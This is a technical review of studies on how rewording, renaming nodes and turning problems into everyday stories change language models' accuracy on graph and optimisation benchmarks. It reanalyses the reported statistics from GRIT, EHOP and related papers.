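Repeated runs measure how much scores vary when the text stays the same. A rephrased item differs from its original in wording as well as setting, and any change in wording can affect a model's answer. *Brittlebench* (2026) rewords well-known benchmarks without changing their meaning and separates the resulting variation in scores from variation due to question difficulty. The rewording affected the scores of recent models, including ones that reason before answering, and sometimes changed their ranking.

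The natural baseline is a second abstract version, reworded but with the same numbers and the same order of edges. For example, "A link of weight 4 joins 0 and 1" might become "Nodes 0 and 1 share an edge whose weight is 4". If accuracy falls from 85% to 82% on this version and to 79% on the parcel story, only three of the six points are specific to the story. The researcher should test that three-point difference directly by pairing each reworded item with its story version. Explaining why the story is harder takes further controls.

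### Several renamings of each item

A single renaming may happen to make an item harder. Someone who knows France will be tempted by the wrong route if Lyon stands for node 1, but less so if Tokyo does. Renaming each item in five different ways averages out these effects, but the resulting 1,000 versions of 200 items aren't independent, because the five versions of a hard graph are all likely to be hard.

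Miller shows how much it matters to account for related questions, using MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. For an Anthropic model, the standard error is 0.86 points if the 2,500 questions are treated as independent, and 1.62 if they are grouped by problem. The 2,500 questions therefore give only about as much precision as 700 independent ones. Renamed versions of the same graph are probably at least as similar to each other as translations of the same problem are.

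The remedy is to cluster the standard errors by item. If every item has the same number of renamed versions, a researcher can subtract the average score on an item's five renamed versions from its score on the original, then calculate the standard error from the 200 differences. A researcher can also resample whole items, keeping all versions of an item together, and measure how much the gap varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this resampling with paraphrased questions. It also checks the whole procedure by comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero.

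Clustering by item doesn't help if all the items share the same story. With one parcel template, even 10,000 graphs would show only how the model handles that template. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) describes a similar problem in evaluations that use language models as judges. In two of its applications, standard errors that ignored factors such as prompt wording and the choice of judge were 53% to 70% too small, and the problem got worse with larger samples. A claim about stories in general needs many stories, and its error bars have to reflect how much results vary between them.

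Testing several naming schemes also makes it more likely that one result will look significant by luck. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of altered French questions, compares six models at two levels of alteration on four measures, for 48 comparisons. Even if none of the alterations had an effect, two or three of the 48 p-values would fall below 0.05 on average. The study uses Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. If the worked example had the smallest p-value among four naming schemes, the correction would raise it from 0.036 to about 0.14.

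## What happens when only the names change

Few published experiments change only the names of the nodes. Many also change how the text describes an edge, the order of the edges, or the kind of answer the model must give, and some of the largest reported effects come from these mixed comparisons.

### First names, politicians and television characters

In a 2023 study, Fatemi and colleagues gave Google's PaLM models 500 random graphs with 5 to 20 nodes and asked them to do six simple tasks, such as counting the nodes, listing a node's neighbours and deciding whether the graph contains a cycle. The nodes' names were integers, letters, common English first names, first names of American politicians, or names of characters from *South Park* or *Game of Thrones*.

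Most of the nine descriptions in the study differ in more than names. Those with integers give each edge as a pair of numbers or list each node's neighbours. The one with letters uses arrows and opens by telling the model it is a graph analyst. No description with integers has the same wording as one with people's names, so the study can't isolate the effect of replacing numbers with names.

Two pairs of descriptions differ only in the names. In one pair, the characters from two television series "are friends", and in the other, ordinary first names and politicians "are connected". The table shows how often each model was right about cycles when the prompt contained no worked examples.

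| Model | *South Park* | *Game of Thrones* | First names | Politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 80.4% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 81.0% |
| PaLM 2 XXS | 26.6% | 51.8% | 74.4% | 73.2% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 15.2% |
| PaLM 2 S | 40.6% | 75.0% | 83.2% | 83.6% |

Swapping one television series for the other changed PaLM 2 S's score by 34 points, but the models probably weren't finding cycles with either set of names. About 82% of the graphs contain a cycle, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 82%, and no model did much better than that. The names probably only changed how readily the models said "yes". A model that always answered "no" would still score 18%, so the scores of zero must have a different cause. PaLM 2 XS probably gave answers that the grading program couldn't recognise.

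On the other five tasks, changing the names hardly affected PaLM 62B's accuracy. Eight of the ten differences within the two pairs were below 2 points, and the largest was 4.6. With 500 graphs and an accuracy of about 10%, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 2 points. PaLM 2 S had one difference too large to be explained by chance. It counted the nodes correctly in 48.4% of graphs with ordinary first names and 37.8% of graphs with politicians' names.

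Fatemi and colleagues also conclude that integer names help when the answer is a number. When the prompt included worked examples with reasoning, PaLM 62B counted the nodes correctly 57.0% of the time if the edges were pairs of integers, and 15.2% to 23.0% of the time if the nodes were people. Without examples, it did worse with pairs of integers (18.8%) than with people (22.0% to 24.2%). Counting is also a special case, because if the nodes run from 0 to 8, the highest number shows that there are nine of them, whereas a list of names has to be counted.

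The wording of the edges can have a large effect even when the names stay the same. In another experiment, Fatemi et al. replaced "friends" with a random mix of relationships, such as colleagues, neighbours and classmates. PaLM 2 XXS's accuracy on cycles rose from 65.2% to 84.4%.

### Words and ID codes with GPT-4

Dai and colleagues changed the names in a graph of English words and their relations. One version identified each node by its ID code in the dataset, and the other by the word itself. GPT-4 had to decide whether a path led from one node to another and, if so, give the path. This allows two scores, one for the yes-or-no answer alone and a stricter one that also requires a valid path. These are the results when the text listed the edges one by one:

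| Distance between the nodes | Answer right, codes | Answer right, words | Path also valid, codes | Path also valid, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 100% | 100% | 64.0% | 97.0% |
| 2 steps | 100% | 100% | 64.9% | 80.9% |
| 3 steps | 98.1% | 100% | 48.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 steps | 78.1% | 95.2% | 12.2% | 33.3% |
| More than 5 steps | 65.4% | 91.5% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Path only in the opposite direction | 17.5% | 7.5% | – | – |

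For the most distant nodes, words raised the share of correct answers by 26 points, but GPT-4 could support its "yes" with a real path in only 5% of cases. When the correct answer was "no" because the path ran only the other way, words made GPT-4 less accurate. Much of the apparent gain therefore comes from answering "yes" more often, as with the PaLM models and cycles. Averaged over all question types, accuracy rose only from 71.7% to 72.6%.

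The gain on nodes one step apart looks more genuine. Their path is a single edge, and GPT-4 reported it correctly 97% of the time with words and 64% with codes. Codes may be easier to miscopy, or GPT-4 may have used what it knew about the words, which could connect a dress with clothing without the graph. The test can't separate these explanations. Giving two nodes the same name, as with "clothing" in this graph, can also create a path that the original lacks, so a few of the answers marked wrong may have been right for the text that GPT-4 saw.

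Dai and colleagues also report that accuracy on connectivity falls when random numbers or characters replace the usual node numbers. They suggest that models learn which nodes tend to go together and rely on those combinations. Their evidence comes from small GPT-2 models trained from scratch on up to 180,000 graph questions. This explanation is plausible for a model that has seen the same few node numbers thousands of times, but extending it to GPT-4, which learned mostly from ordinary text, is a guess.

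### Shuffling the numbers

Herbst and colleagues ran a more controlled test by keeping the integers but shuffling them among the nodes. In the four-city problem, this would mean calling Paris 2 instead of 0 and Tokyo 0 instead of 2. Because the sentences and the set of names stay the same, the test shows whether the model relies on the numbering. It can't show how a model handles meaningful names, since the names are still integers.

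The experiment used 49 tasks from Erdős, a benchmark of graph problems, with 100 graphs per task and ten random renumberings of each graph. The models were Qwen 2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 and 120 billion, and two versions of G1, which other researchers made by training the Qwen models on Erdős problems. That training had raised the larger Qwen model's accuracy from 34% to 69%.

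Renumbering changed G1's accuracy more than Qwen's, and the bipartite matching task shows why. In this task, the nodes form two groups, every edge joins a node in one group to a node in the other, and the model has to pair as many linked nodes as possible without using any node twice. In the original Erdős data, one group always has the lowest numbers and the other has the rest. A model trained on such data can learn to tell the groups apart by number without looking at the edges. Shuffling the numbers removes this clue, and accuracy falls.

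Herbst and colleagues nevertheless conclude that this kind of training makes models less sensitive to numbering. The two findings are compatible because they come from different measurements. One is how much a model's accuracy drops when the original numbering is changed. The other, used for tasks with numerical answers, is how widely a model's answers for the same graph vary across the ten renumberings. G1's answers varied less, mainly because more of them were correct, and correct answers for the same graph agree. On some of the hardest tasks, its answers became more consistent without becoming much more accurate.

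The comparison with the original numbering also involves a change in edge order. The original problems list their edges in the order of a breadth-first search, while Herbst and colleagues sorted the edges numerically after each renumbering. The new order probably explains little of the change in accuracy, because accuracy stayed close to the baseline when they sorted the edges but kept the original numbers. Putting the edges in a completely random order, however, greatly reduced the trained models' accuracy. On unweighted shortest paths, the larger G1 model scored 74% with a sorted list and an average of 49% with shuffled ones. The Qwen model it was made from scored 30% and 31%, and gpt-oss-120B scored about 98% with both.

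Replacing a graph's node numbers with city names can change the order of the whole edge list. If the program sorts the edges again after renaming, Lyon comes before Paris even if Paris replaced a lower number. It is safer to set the order using the original numbers and then replace each number where it stands.

Syntax had a similar effect. Herbst and colleagues wrote the same edges as plain text, as JSON and as code for two Python libraries, NetworkX and PyG. Accuracy on a typical task varied across the four formats with a standard deviation of about 10 points for the two G1 models, 6 for the Qwen models, 5.4 for gpt-oss-20B and 3.5 for gpt-oss-120B. Most of G1's variation came from PyG, which lists the starting nodes of all the edges and then all the end nodes. The reader has to count positions to match them, so PyG adds work as well as changing the problem's appearance. The largest model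 still averaged 88% in each of the other three formats.

### Shortest paths under four naming schemes

GRIT, the benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, includes the most direct comparison of names. They tested eight models on shortest-path problems under its four naming schemes, in both abstract and realistic wording. The table's last two columns show how much the four scores varied, as a standard deviation in points, and how much they could have varied from sampling error alone if the names made no difference.

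| Model and wording | Canonical | Random IDs | Semantic | Noisy | Spread | Possible by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abstract wording** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5-nano | 83.3% | 66.7% | 75.0% | 70.0% | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 96.6% | 91.5% | 93.2% | 96.7% | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen-plus | 80.4% | 82.0% | 82.4% | 84.3% | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% | 13.3% | 51.7% | 40.0% | 17.1 | 6.0 |
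| Kimi K2 Thinking | 37.2% | 23.3% | 41.9% | 22.7% | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 61.7% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 60.0% | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.0% | 40.0% | 51.7% | 51.7% | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 10.0% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 13.3% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| **Realistic wording** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5-nano | 71.7% | 76.7% | 68.3% | 65.0% | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 86.4% | 94.9% | 91.5% | 90.0% | 3.5 | 3.8 |
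| Qwen-plus | 72.6% | 76.5% | 84.3% | 74.5% | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 68.3% | 65.0% | 56.7% | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 20.9% | 14.0% | 25.6% | 18.2% | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 50.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 48.3% | 2.4 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.3% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 48.3% | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 10.0% | 8.3% | 3.3% | 8.3% | 2.9 | 3.4 |

Yuan and colleagues describe these results as "high volatility" and conclude that current models lack a consistent understanding of structure, but the results support a weaker claim. Although the paper doesn't give the number of questions behind each percentage, the percentages suggest 59 or 60 for most models, 50 or 51 for Qwen-plus, and only 43 or 44 for Kimi. With 60 questions, one more correct answer adds 1.7 points, and a model with a true accuracy of 50% will often score 44% or 56% by chance.

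In 11 of the 16 rows, including every row with realistic wording, the measured spread is smaller than the spread that chance could produce. The names may still have made a difference in those rows. The figures in the last column are calculated as if the four sets of questions were unrelated samples, but all four schemes use the same graphs, which tends to make the scores more alike. Results for each question would allow a paired test.

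Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with abstract wording is a clear exception. It answered 14, 8, 31 and 24 of 60 questions correctly under the four schemes, and a spread at least that large would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.00002. For GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-4B and Kimi, whose spreads also look large, the same test gives probabilities between 0.13 and 0.18.

Even Gemini's result may have little to do with reading graphs. The published examples ask for a path or a route, but the stored answer is its length. In the story about the walk to the hospital, the question is which route to take, and the expected answer is 16. GRIT requires a strict match, so unless the prompt also asks for the length, a model that replies with the correct route will be marked wrong. If some names made Gemini more likely to reply with a route, the scores would vary in this way. The jump from an average of 32% with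 abstract wording to 62% with realistic wording would also be easier to explain, since adding a story seldom makes it much easier for small models to find shortest paths.

Kimi's scores are suspicious too. It is a large reasoning model, but the far smaller Qwen3-4B beat it under every naming scheme. About a quarter of Kimi's questions also seem to be missing from the count. Both would make sense if many of its answers hit a length or time limit, though the paper doesn't mention one.

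### The case against random IDs

With abstract wording, the eight models averaged 56.6% accuracy with canonical numbers, 46.5% with random IDs, 57.8% with semantic names and 54.8% with noisy ones. Seven of the eight models were less accurate with random IDs than with canonical numbers, a pattern that can be convincing even if no single model's result is convincing alone. For Qwen-plus, the exception, the two accuracies differed by less than two points.

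If all the answers were independent, a ten-point difference over this many questions would be 3.7 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. But the models all answered questions about the same graphs, so an unlucky set of IDs could have hurt several of them at once. The effect also disappears with realistic wording, where the averages were 52.7% for canonical numbers and 53.4% for random IDs. Random IDs probably make abstract problems harder for some of these models, but a new sample of graphs would test this better than further analysis of the current one.

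The noisy scheme has a surprisingly small effect, considering the extra work it involves. Its averages are only about two points below those of the canonical scheme in both wordings. Two of the stronger models, DeepSeek 3.2 and Qwen-plus, got their best scores on the abstract wording with it.

Yuan and colleagues say that open models do badly with random IDs, while closed models, given realistic wording, do slightly worse with canonical numbers than with meaningful names. These labels are misleading because DeepSeek 3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking, both in the closed group, have public weights, and the "open" group consists of three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. The claim about closed models rests on an average difference of 5.3 points, or about 1.5 standard errors, and GPT-5-nano does better with canonical numbers.

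Changing the wording had a more consistent effect than changing the names. Averaged over the naming schemes, seven of the eight models did worse with realistic wording, by 1 to 12 points. Gemini gained 30 points, so the overall averages are close, at 53.9% for abstract wording and 52.9% for realistic wording.

All eight models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. DeepSeek 3.2, the strongest of them on this task, got about 90% or more right in seven of its eight sets, which leaves little room for names to make a difference. Detecting an effect in a model that makes three mistakes in 60 questions would require larger graphs or many more questions.

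### Training a model to ignore names

G1 learned from problems with one numbering and one format, and it picked up clues from both. Yuan and colleagues tried to prevent this by training GRAIN on the same graphs with many different names and stories. GRAIN, which is based on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, writes out the graph as structured data, chooses an algorithm, and answers using the result that a solver calculates. Its accuracy therefore depends mainly on how well it extracts the graph from the text.

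Training had two stages. The model first imitated correct solutions that a program had generated, including the calls to the solver. Reinforcement learning followed, in which the model attempts problems and training makes well-rewarded attempts more likely. For an attempt in the right format, the reward is

R = r + |E ∩ Ê| / |E ∪ Ê|

where r is the reward for the answer, E is the set of true edges with their weights, and Ê is the set that the model wrote down. The fraction is the number of edges the two sets share, divided by the number of different edges in both together. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 if no edge is right. A program first translates the names back into the original nodes, so the choice of names can't affect the reward. An attempt in the wrong format gets a fixed penalty.

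Suppose the model reads the four-city problem but leaves out the edge between Tokyo and Marseille. The solver still returns 8, which is correct. If r is 1 for a correct answer, the reward is 1 + 4/5 = 1.8, compared with 2 for a complete graph. A reward based only on the answer would not penalize the missing edge. If the model instead swaps the weights of the two edges to Marseille, the solver returns 7, which is wrong. The model's graph and the correct one share three of seven distinct weighted edges, so the reward is 0 + 3/7, or about 0.43.

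Yuan and colleagues call the fraction an invariance reward, but it scores each version of a problem against the true graph rather than comparing versions with each other. A model that recovers the true graph from every version will treat them all alike, so invariance follows from accuracy, much as it did with G1's more consistent answers.

To see what each part contributed, they trained versions of GRAIN without it:

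| Version | Accuracy | Gap between abstract and realistic wording | Spread across naming schemes | Whole graph exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GRAIN | 96.76% | 1.14 points | 0.7 points | 97.28% |
| Without varied names | 79.21% | 4.11 points | 5.8 points | – |
| Without the reward for edges | 84.73% | 11.14 points | 1.2 points | 63.10% |
| Imitation stage only | 89.10% | – | – | 90.21% |

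The two parts seem to protect against different changes. Without varied names, accuracy differed much more from one naming scheme to another. Without the reward for edges, the naming schemes stayed close together, but the gap between abstract and realistic wording grew to 11 points. The paper gives one result per version, so it is unclear how much would change if the researchers repeated the training, but differences of this size are unlikely to be noise. (The full model's accuracy is 96.76% here and 95.76% in the paper's main results, which the paper doesn't explain.)

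More surprisingly, the share of graphs the model copied perfectly fell from 90% with imitation alone to 63% after reinforcement learning without the reward for edges. One would expect this if training rewarded only answers, because many edges don't affect the answer, so getting them right earns no extra reward. Since 85% of the answers were correct but only 63% of the graphs were, about a fifth of the answers must have been right despite an error in the graph. The same model still scored about 95% on recovering individual edges.

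The full model still made mistakes on larger graphs. It perfectly copied 99.6% of graphs with 10 to 15 nodes, but 93.7% of those with 31 to 40 nodes, which had 285 edges on average. Of its 75 failures in 2,760 questions, 33 were in a format the program couldn't read, 23 had the wrong set of nodes, and 19 had errors only in the edges or weights. By this stage, the model had more trouble keeping track of names than edges.

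### Names and stories the model has not seen

Yuan and colleagues also tested GRAIN on 180 graphs using stories and names kept out of training. Its accuracy fell from 95.76% to 87.96%, a drop of 7.80 points, while the imitation-only model's fell from 89.10% to 73.33%, a drop of 15.77 points. Names and stories changed together, so the results don't show which caused the drops.

Yuan and colleagues emphasise that GRAIN halved the drop in accuracy. GRAIN made fewer mistakes than the other model in both settings, but unfamiliar text increased its error rate by at least as large a factor. GRAIN's error rate rose from 4.2% to 12.0%, nearly three times as high, while the other model's rose from 10.9% to 26.7%, about two and a half times as high.

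The size of the drop is also uncertain. In an appendix that compares GRAIN with another system on 960 of the 1,440 questions in the unseen set, GRAIN's accuracy is 81.25%. With that figure, the drop would be 14.5 points, almost as large as for imitation alone. The 960 questions may be harder than the rest, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

On GraphArena, whose problems come from real networks, GRAIN got 91% right and the imitation-only model got 88%. GRAIN's lead was larger on GRIT, at almost seven points on familiar stories and nearly 15 on new ones. The method's success also depends heavily on the model it starts from. A Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters reached only 47% on GRIT after the same training, up from under 5%.

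## What happens when the story changes

Wang and colleagues ran an early test of a new story in 2023, using the shortest-path problems in NLGraph. They changed "node" to "city", "edge" to "road" and "weight" to "distance". The cities apparently kept their numbers, so the story changed and the names barely did. The model was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. It answered 180 easy problems with 5 to 10 nodes and 200 hard ones with 11 to 20, under five kinds of prompt:

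| Prompt | Easy, nodes | Easy, cities | Hard, nodes | Hard, cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 29.4% | 29.4% | 21.0% | 14.0% |
| Solved examples first | 31.1% | 41.1% | 26.0% | 20.5% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 63.9% | 73.3% | 29.5% | 28.0% |
| The same, majority of five answers | 68.9% | 72.8% | 29.0% | 27.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 8.9% | 6.7% | 7.5% | 2.0% |

Wang and colleagues report that rephrasing the graph problems in terms of cities helped on the easy problems and hurt on the hard ones, and they call the results mixed. Scores fell on the hard problems under all five prompts but rose on the easy ones under only three. Most of the differences are small enough, or nearly small enough, to be due to chance. The largest gain, ten points, is about two standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. Besides differing in size from the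 hard graphs, the easy ones have a much larger share of their possible edges, and their weights run from 1 to 4 instead of 1 to 10.

The last row of the table is unreliable. Wang and colleagues also gave partial credit, with 1 for a shortest path, 1/2 for the next shortest and so on. If only 8.9% of answers gave a shortest path, as the exact score suggests, the average credit could be at most 54.5%, but the paper reports 62.4%. The exact score must also have depended on something else, perhaps on whether the answer included the total length. In the version with cities, partial credit on hard problems rose from 44% to 52% while the exact score fell.

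### Everyday stories in EHOP

EHOP tests the effect of changing the story on a larger scale. Its random set has 150 instances each of graph colouring, the knapsack problem and the travelling salesman problem, with 25 at each of six sizes. Duchnowski and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, and two models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode. All date from 2024 or the first half of 2025 and are far behind today's best models. An answer counts as correct only if it is optimal, so a valid colouring with one colour too many gets no credit.

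The models without built-in reasoning received four kinds of prompt: a solved example, an instruction to think step by step, an example with written reasoning, and a request for a program that passes the problem to a solver. The table shows accuracy on the textbook version and the average change, in points, when the same instances appear as three everyday stories.

| Problem and prompt | GPT-4o textbook | Stories | Llama textbook | Stories | Qwen3 textbook | Stories |
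|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Colouring** | | | | | | |
| Example | 42.0% | −6.2 | 9.3% | −6.2 | 17.3% | −3.7 |
| Step by step | 60.7% | −6.5 | 38.7% | −17.8 | 34.7% | +16.4 |
| Example with reasoning | 60.0% | −4.7 | 52.0% | −19.6 | 54.7% | −1.4 |
| Solver program | 56.0% | −43.8 | 14.0% | +20.7 | 12.0% | +5.6 |
| **Knapsack** | | | | | | |
| Example | 22.7% | −2.0 | 15.3% | −1.5 | 14.0% | −5.8 |
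| Step by step | 48.0% | −1.8 | 37.3% | −4.9 | 29.3% | −4.6 |
| Example with reasoning | 50.0% | −2.2 | 37.3% | −4.4 | 36.7% | −2.0 |
| Solver program | 89.3% | −7.5 | 51.3% | −0.9 | 45.3% | −6.9 |
| **Travelling salesman** | | | | | | |
| Example | 34.7% | −8.3 | 28.7% | −14.0 | 27.3% | −13.7 |
| Step by step | 31.3% | −1.7 | 25.3% | −5.5 | 27.3% | −15.1 |
| Example with reasoning | 37.3% | −9.1 | 25.3% | −8.0 | 27.3% | −5.5 |
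| Solver program | 86.0% | −37.1 | 15.3% | −11.5 | 13.3% | +4.7 |

Stories lowered accuracy in 32 of the 36 comparisons, and the median change was −5.5 points. Among the everyday stories, only two drops exceeded 20 points, both when GPT-4o wrote solver programs. Duchnowski and colleagues write that textbook problems are often more than 20 points easier than the other versions, but this applies mostly to the inverted versions, which reverse the rule.

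Few of these drops would be convincing alone. At an accuracy of about 50%, chance typically produces a difference of nearly five points between 150 textbook answers and 450 story answers. Their consistency across the 36 comparisons is better evidence, although the comparisons aren't independent because they reuse the same instances.

On colouring, a simple greedy method beat the models without built-in reasoning under every prompt. A greedy method makes the choice that looks best at each step and never revisits it. This one starts with the node that has the most neighbours and gives each node the first colour that doesn't clash. It found an optimal colouring for 98% of the instances, compared with 60.7% for GPT-4o's best prompt. Duchnowski and colleagues therefore built a second, harder set from instances that their greedy methods don't solve, with 100 instances for colouring and 150 for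 each of the other problems.

The effect of stories nearly disappears on the hard set. Accuracy was lower with stories in 22 of 36 comparisons, and the median change was about one point. One reason is that many textbook scores were already too low to fall much. Llama, for example, solved 1% of the textbook colouring problems when given an example without reasoning.

On hard knapsack problems, stories raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 14.7% to 24.2% when the prompt included an example with reasoning. Duchnowski and colleagues list six possible explanations for such knapsack results, such as clearer stories or better coverage in the training data, but don't test them. Their selection of instances may also matter, because they chose hard instances on which greedy reasoning always fails, and the example in the prompt uses greedy reasoning. A model that follows the example closely on the textbook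 version will therefore do badly, and a story could raise its score by making it follow the example less closely.

Problem size also affects the results. Duchnowski and colleagues tried OPRO, which repeatedly prompts a model to improve its solution, on 25 instances with five cities and 25 with nine. With five cities, GPT-4o found the shortest round trip every time in both the textbook and story versions. With nine cities, it succeeded on 36% of the textbook versions and about 5% of the story versions.

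### Shirts, monuments and impossible colourings

In *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) used a version of the colouring task that can reveal a different effect of stories. They asked for a valid colouring with a fixed number of colours, or a statement that none exists, rather than for the fewest colours. In one story, friends must not wear shirts of the same colour. In another, cities joined by a highway must not build monuments to the same person.

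The effect of the story depended on the model. When the problems were about shirts, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved fewer of the problems that have a solution but correctly rejected more of those that don't. At least part of the change was therefore that they answered "impossible" more often. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than average on the shirt versions of both kinds of problem, and GPT-4o did about average.

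A small change in wording, with no story added, had a similar effect. In one mathematical version, the model had to say whether a colouring was possible, and in another it had to provide one or state that it was impossible. When the results differed, models generally did worse with the second version on problems that have no solution. A benchmark with only solvable problems would not reveal this kind of shift, and a change in scores could be mistaken for a loss of skill.

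A follow-up paper, *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, tested newer reasoning models on 500 graphs with eight nodes, five times in each wording. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on more than 10% of the solvable problems in mathematical wording and more than 20% with the shirts. OpenAI's o3-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, both set to high reasoning effort, made no mistakes in mathematical wording. With the shirts, o3-mini made 2 mistakes in 2,500 answers and Grok made 5, which were two responses repeated word for word. At low effort, Grok did better with the shirts than in mathematical wording.

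The shirt story also replaces numbers with names such as Alice and Bob, so the names could explain part of the difference. EHOP avoids this by keeping the numbers.

### Turning a story into a program

The two largest drops in EHOP occur when GPT-4o writes a Python program that describes the problem as an integer linear program, which consists of whole-number unknowns, inequalities they must satisfy and a total to minimise or maximise. A solver then finds the optimal values, so GPT-4o only has to translate the problem correctly and convert those values into an answer.

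GPT-4o's accuracy on colouring fell from 56.0% to an average of 12.2% in the stories, with 26.0% for the student groups, 10.0% for the birthday parties and 0.7% for the taekwondo tournament. In the tournament story, 98.7% of the programs failed to run. The programs for the student groups and birthday parties usually ran, but about half of the answers used more groups or parties than necessary.

GPT-4o may have understood the tournament even when its code failed to run. Duchnowski and colleagues had it write the same kind of description in a plain file format instead of Python. Only 8.7% of the tournament descriptions then failed, and accuracy rose to 19.3%. In this format, GPT-4o even did slightly better on the party story (44.7%) than on the textbook version (42.0%), so the output format caused much of the 43.8-point drop. For knapsack, accuracy in the file format was between 98.7% and 100%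 on the textbook version and all three stories.

Llama's colouring results moved in the opposite direction. Its average accuracy rose from 14.0% with the textbook wording to 34.7% with stories. Its Python programs failed to run for 46.7% of the textbook instances but only 8.7% of the student-group versions, so familiarity with a textbook problem doesn't guarantee a program that runs. Qwen3's score also rose, but the paper's detailed figures for it repeat Llama's, so the reason can't be traced.

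If stories lower scores because the model doesn't recognise the problem, naming the problem should help. Duchnowski and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4o that the problem resembled graph colouring, knapsack or the travelling salesman. They tried the hint on the textbook version and one story for each problem. Their results table compares the score on that story with the hint to the average score on all three stories without it, so the figures below instead compare scores on the same story with and without the hint.

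| Story and prompt | Textbook | Story | Textbook with hint | Story with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student groups, reasoning | 60.0% | 57.3% | 66.0% | 62.7% |
| Lemonade stand, reasoning | 50.0% | 52.7% | 34.0% | 52.0% |
| UN seating, reasoning | 37.3% | 31.3% | 36.7% | 30.7% |
| Student groups, solver | 56.0% | 26.0% | 48.0% | 62.7% |
| Lemonade stand, solver | 89.3% | 84.7% | 88.7% | 88.0% |
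| UN seating, solver | 86.0% | 54.0% | 89.3% | 46.7% |

The hint clearly helped only with the student groups, where it more than doubled GPT-4o's accuracy when the model wrote solver programs. This suggests that GPT-4o already knew how to write a good colouring program but hadn't recognised that the story needed one. With the hint, the UN seating score fell by seven points. Duchnowski and colleagues note that GPT-4o solved knapsack stories more accurately than textbook problems when given the hint, but the hint left the lemonade score almost unchanged and lowered the textbook score by 16 points.

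### When the rule is reversed

The inverted versions have a much larger effect on colouring. With an example and written reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 0.7%, or one instance out of 150. DeepSeek-R1 solved every textbook instance and lost 2.9 points in the stories, but 62.0 points when the rule was inverted. Inversion changes the task, so these drops don't measure brittleness.

For the other two problems, the effect depended heavily on the particular inversion. GPT-4o's accuracy on inverted knapsack problems stayed within five points of its accuracy on the standard version under every prompt, but on inverted travelling salesman problems it fell by 9 to 21 points.

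EHOP also tells the inverted problems as stories, which allows a comparison with the reversed rule held fixed. For colouring, the stories were nearly always easier:

| Model and prompt | Standard textbook | Inverted textbook | Inverted student groups | Inverted parties | Inverted tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, example with reasoning | 60.0% | 0.7% | 47.3% | 26.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o, solver program | 56.0% | 14.7% | 40.7% | 34.0% | 0% |
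| Llama, example with reasoning | 52.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 18.0% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, question only | 100.0% | 38.0% | 86.7% | 79.3% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, solver program | 91.3% | 51.3% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3 thinking, question only | 77.3% | 34.7% | 42.7% | 41.3% | 37.3% |

R1 can solve inverted colouring problems of this size, since it solved about 81% of them when they were written as stories. It solved only 38% of the textbook versions, probably because the words "nodes", "connected" and "fewest colors" led it to apply the usual rule. R1 mentioned graph colouring or a closely related term in its reasoning on every inverted textbook instance, and 74 of its 150 answers were complete colourings that broke the reversed rule.

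Duchnowski and colleagues checked how often a wrong answer to an inverted problem would have been optimal under the ordinary rule. For GPT-4o, the average over the three problems was 10% with an example and reasoning, and 16% with solver programs. They conclude that overlooking a word does not fully explain the difficulty. But the shares were 28.6% and 46.5% for colouring, and below 1% for the other two problems. Applying the ordinary rule therefore explains a good part of the colouring failures and almost none of the others.

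Some of the stories' advantage could also come from clearer wording rather than the lack of textbook vocabulary. The textbook version uses the rule "no two unconnected nodes have the same color", which is easy to misread. The student story allows only friends to share a group, then repeats the rule in other words. Testing a textbook version with the rule "nodes may share a color only if they are connected" would help separate the effect of clarity from that of vocabulary.

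### DeepSeek-R1 and its token limit

R1's results on the standard problems give little evidence that stories lower performance in general. Its score changed by an average of −2.9 points for colouring, −0.3 for knapsack and −12.0 for the travelling salesman. The knapsack average is close to zero because large changes in opposite directions nearly cancel out. R1 solved 62.7% of the textbook instances, compared with 52.0% when they were framed as lemonade sales, 54.7% as sightseeing and 80.7% as party decorations.

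Duchnowski and colleagues read 100 of R1's failed responses to problems it had to work out without a solver. In 93 of them, R1 reached the token limit, about 10,000 tokens, before settling on an answer. They say R1 tries as many solutions as it can and checks each conclusion repeatedly.

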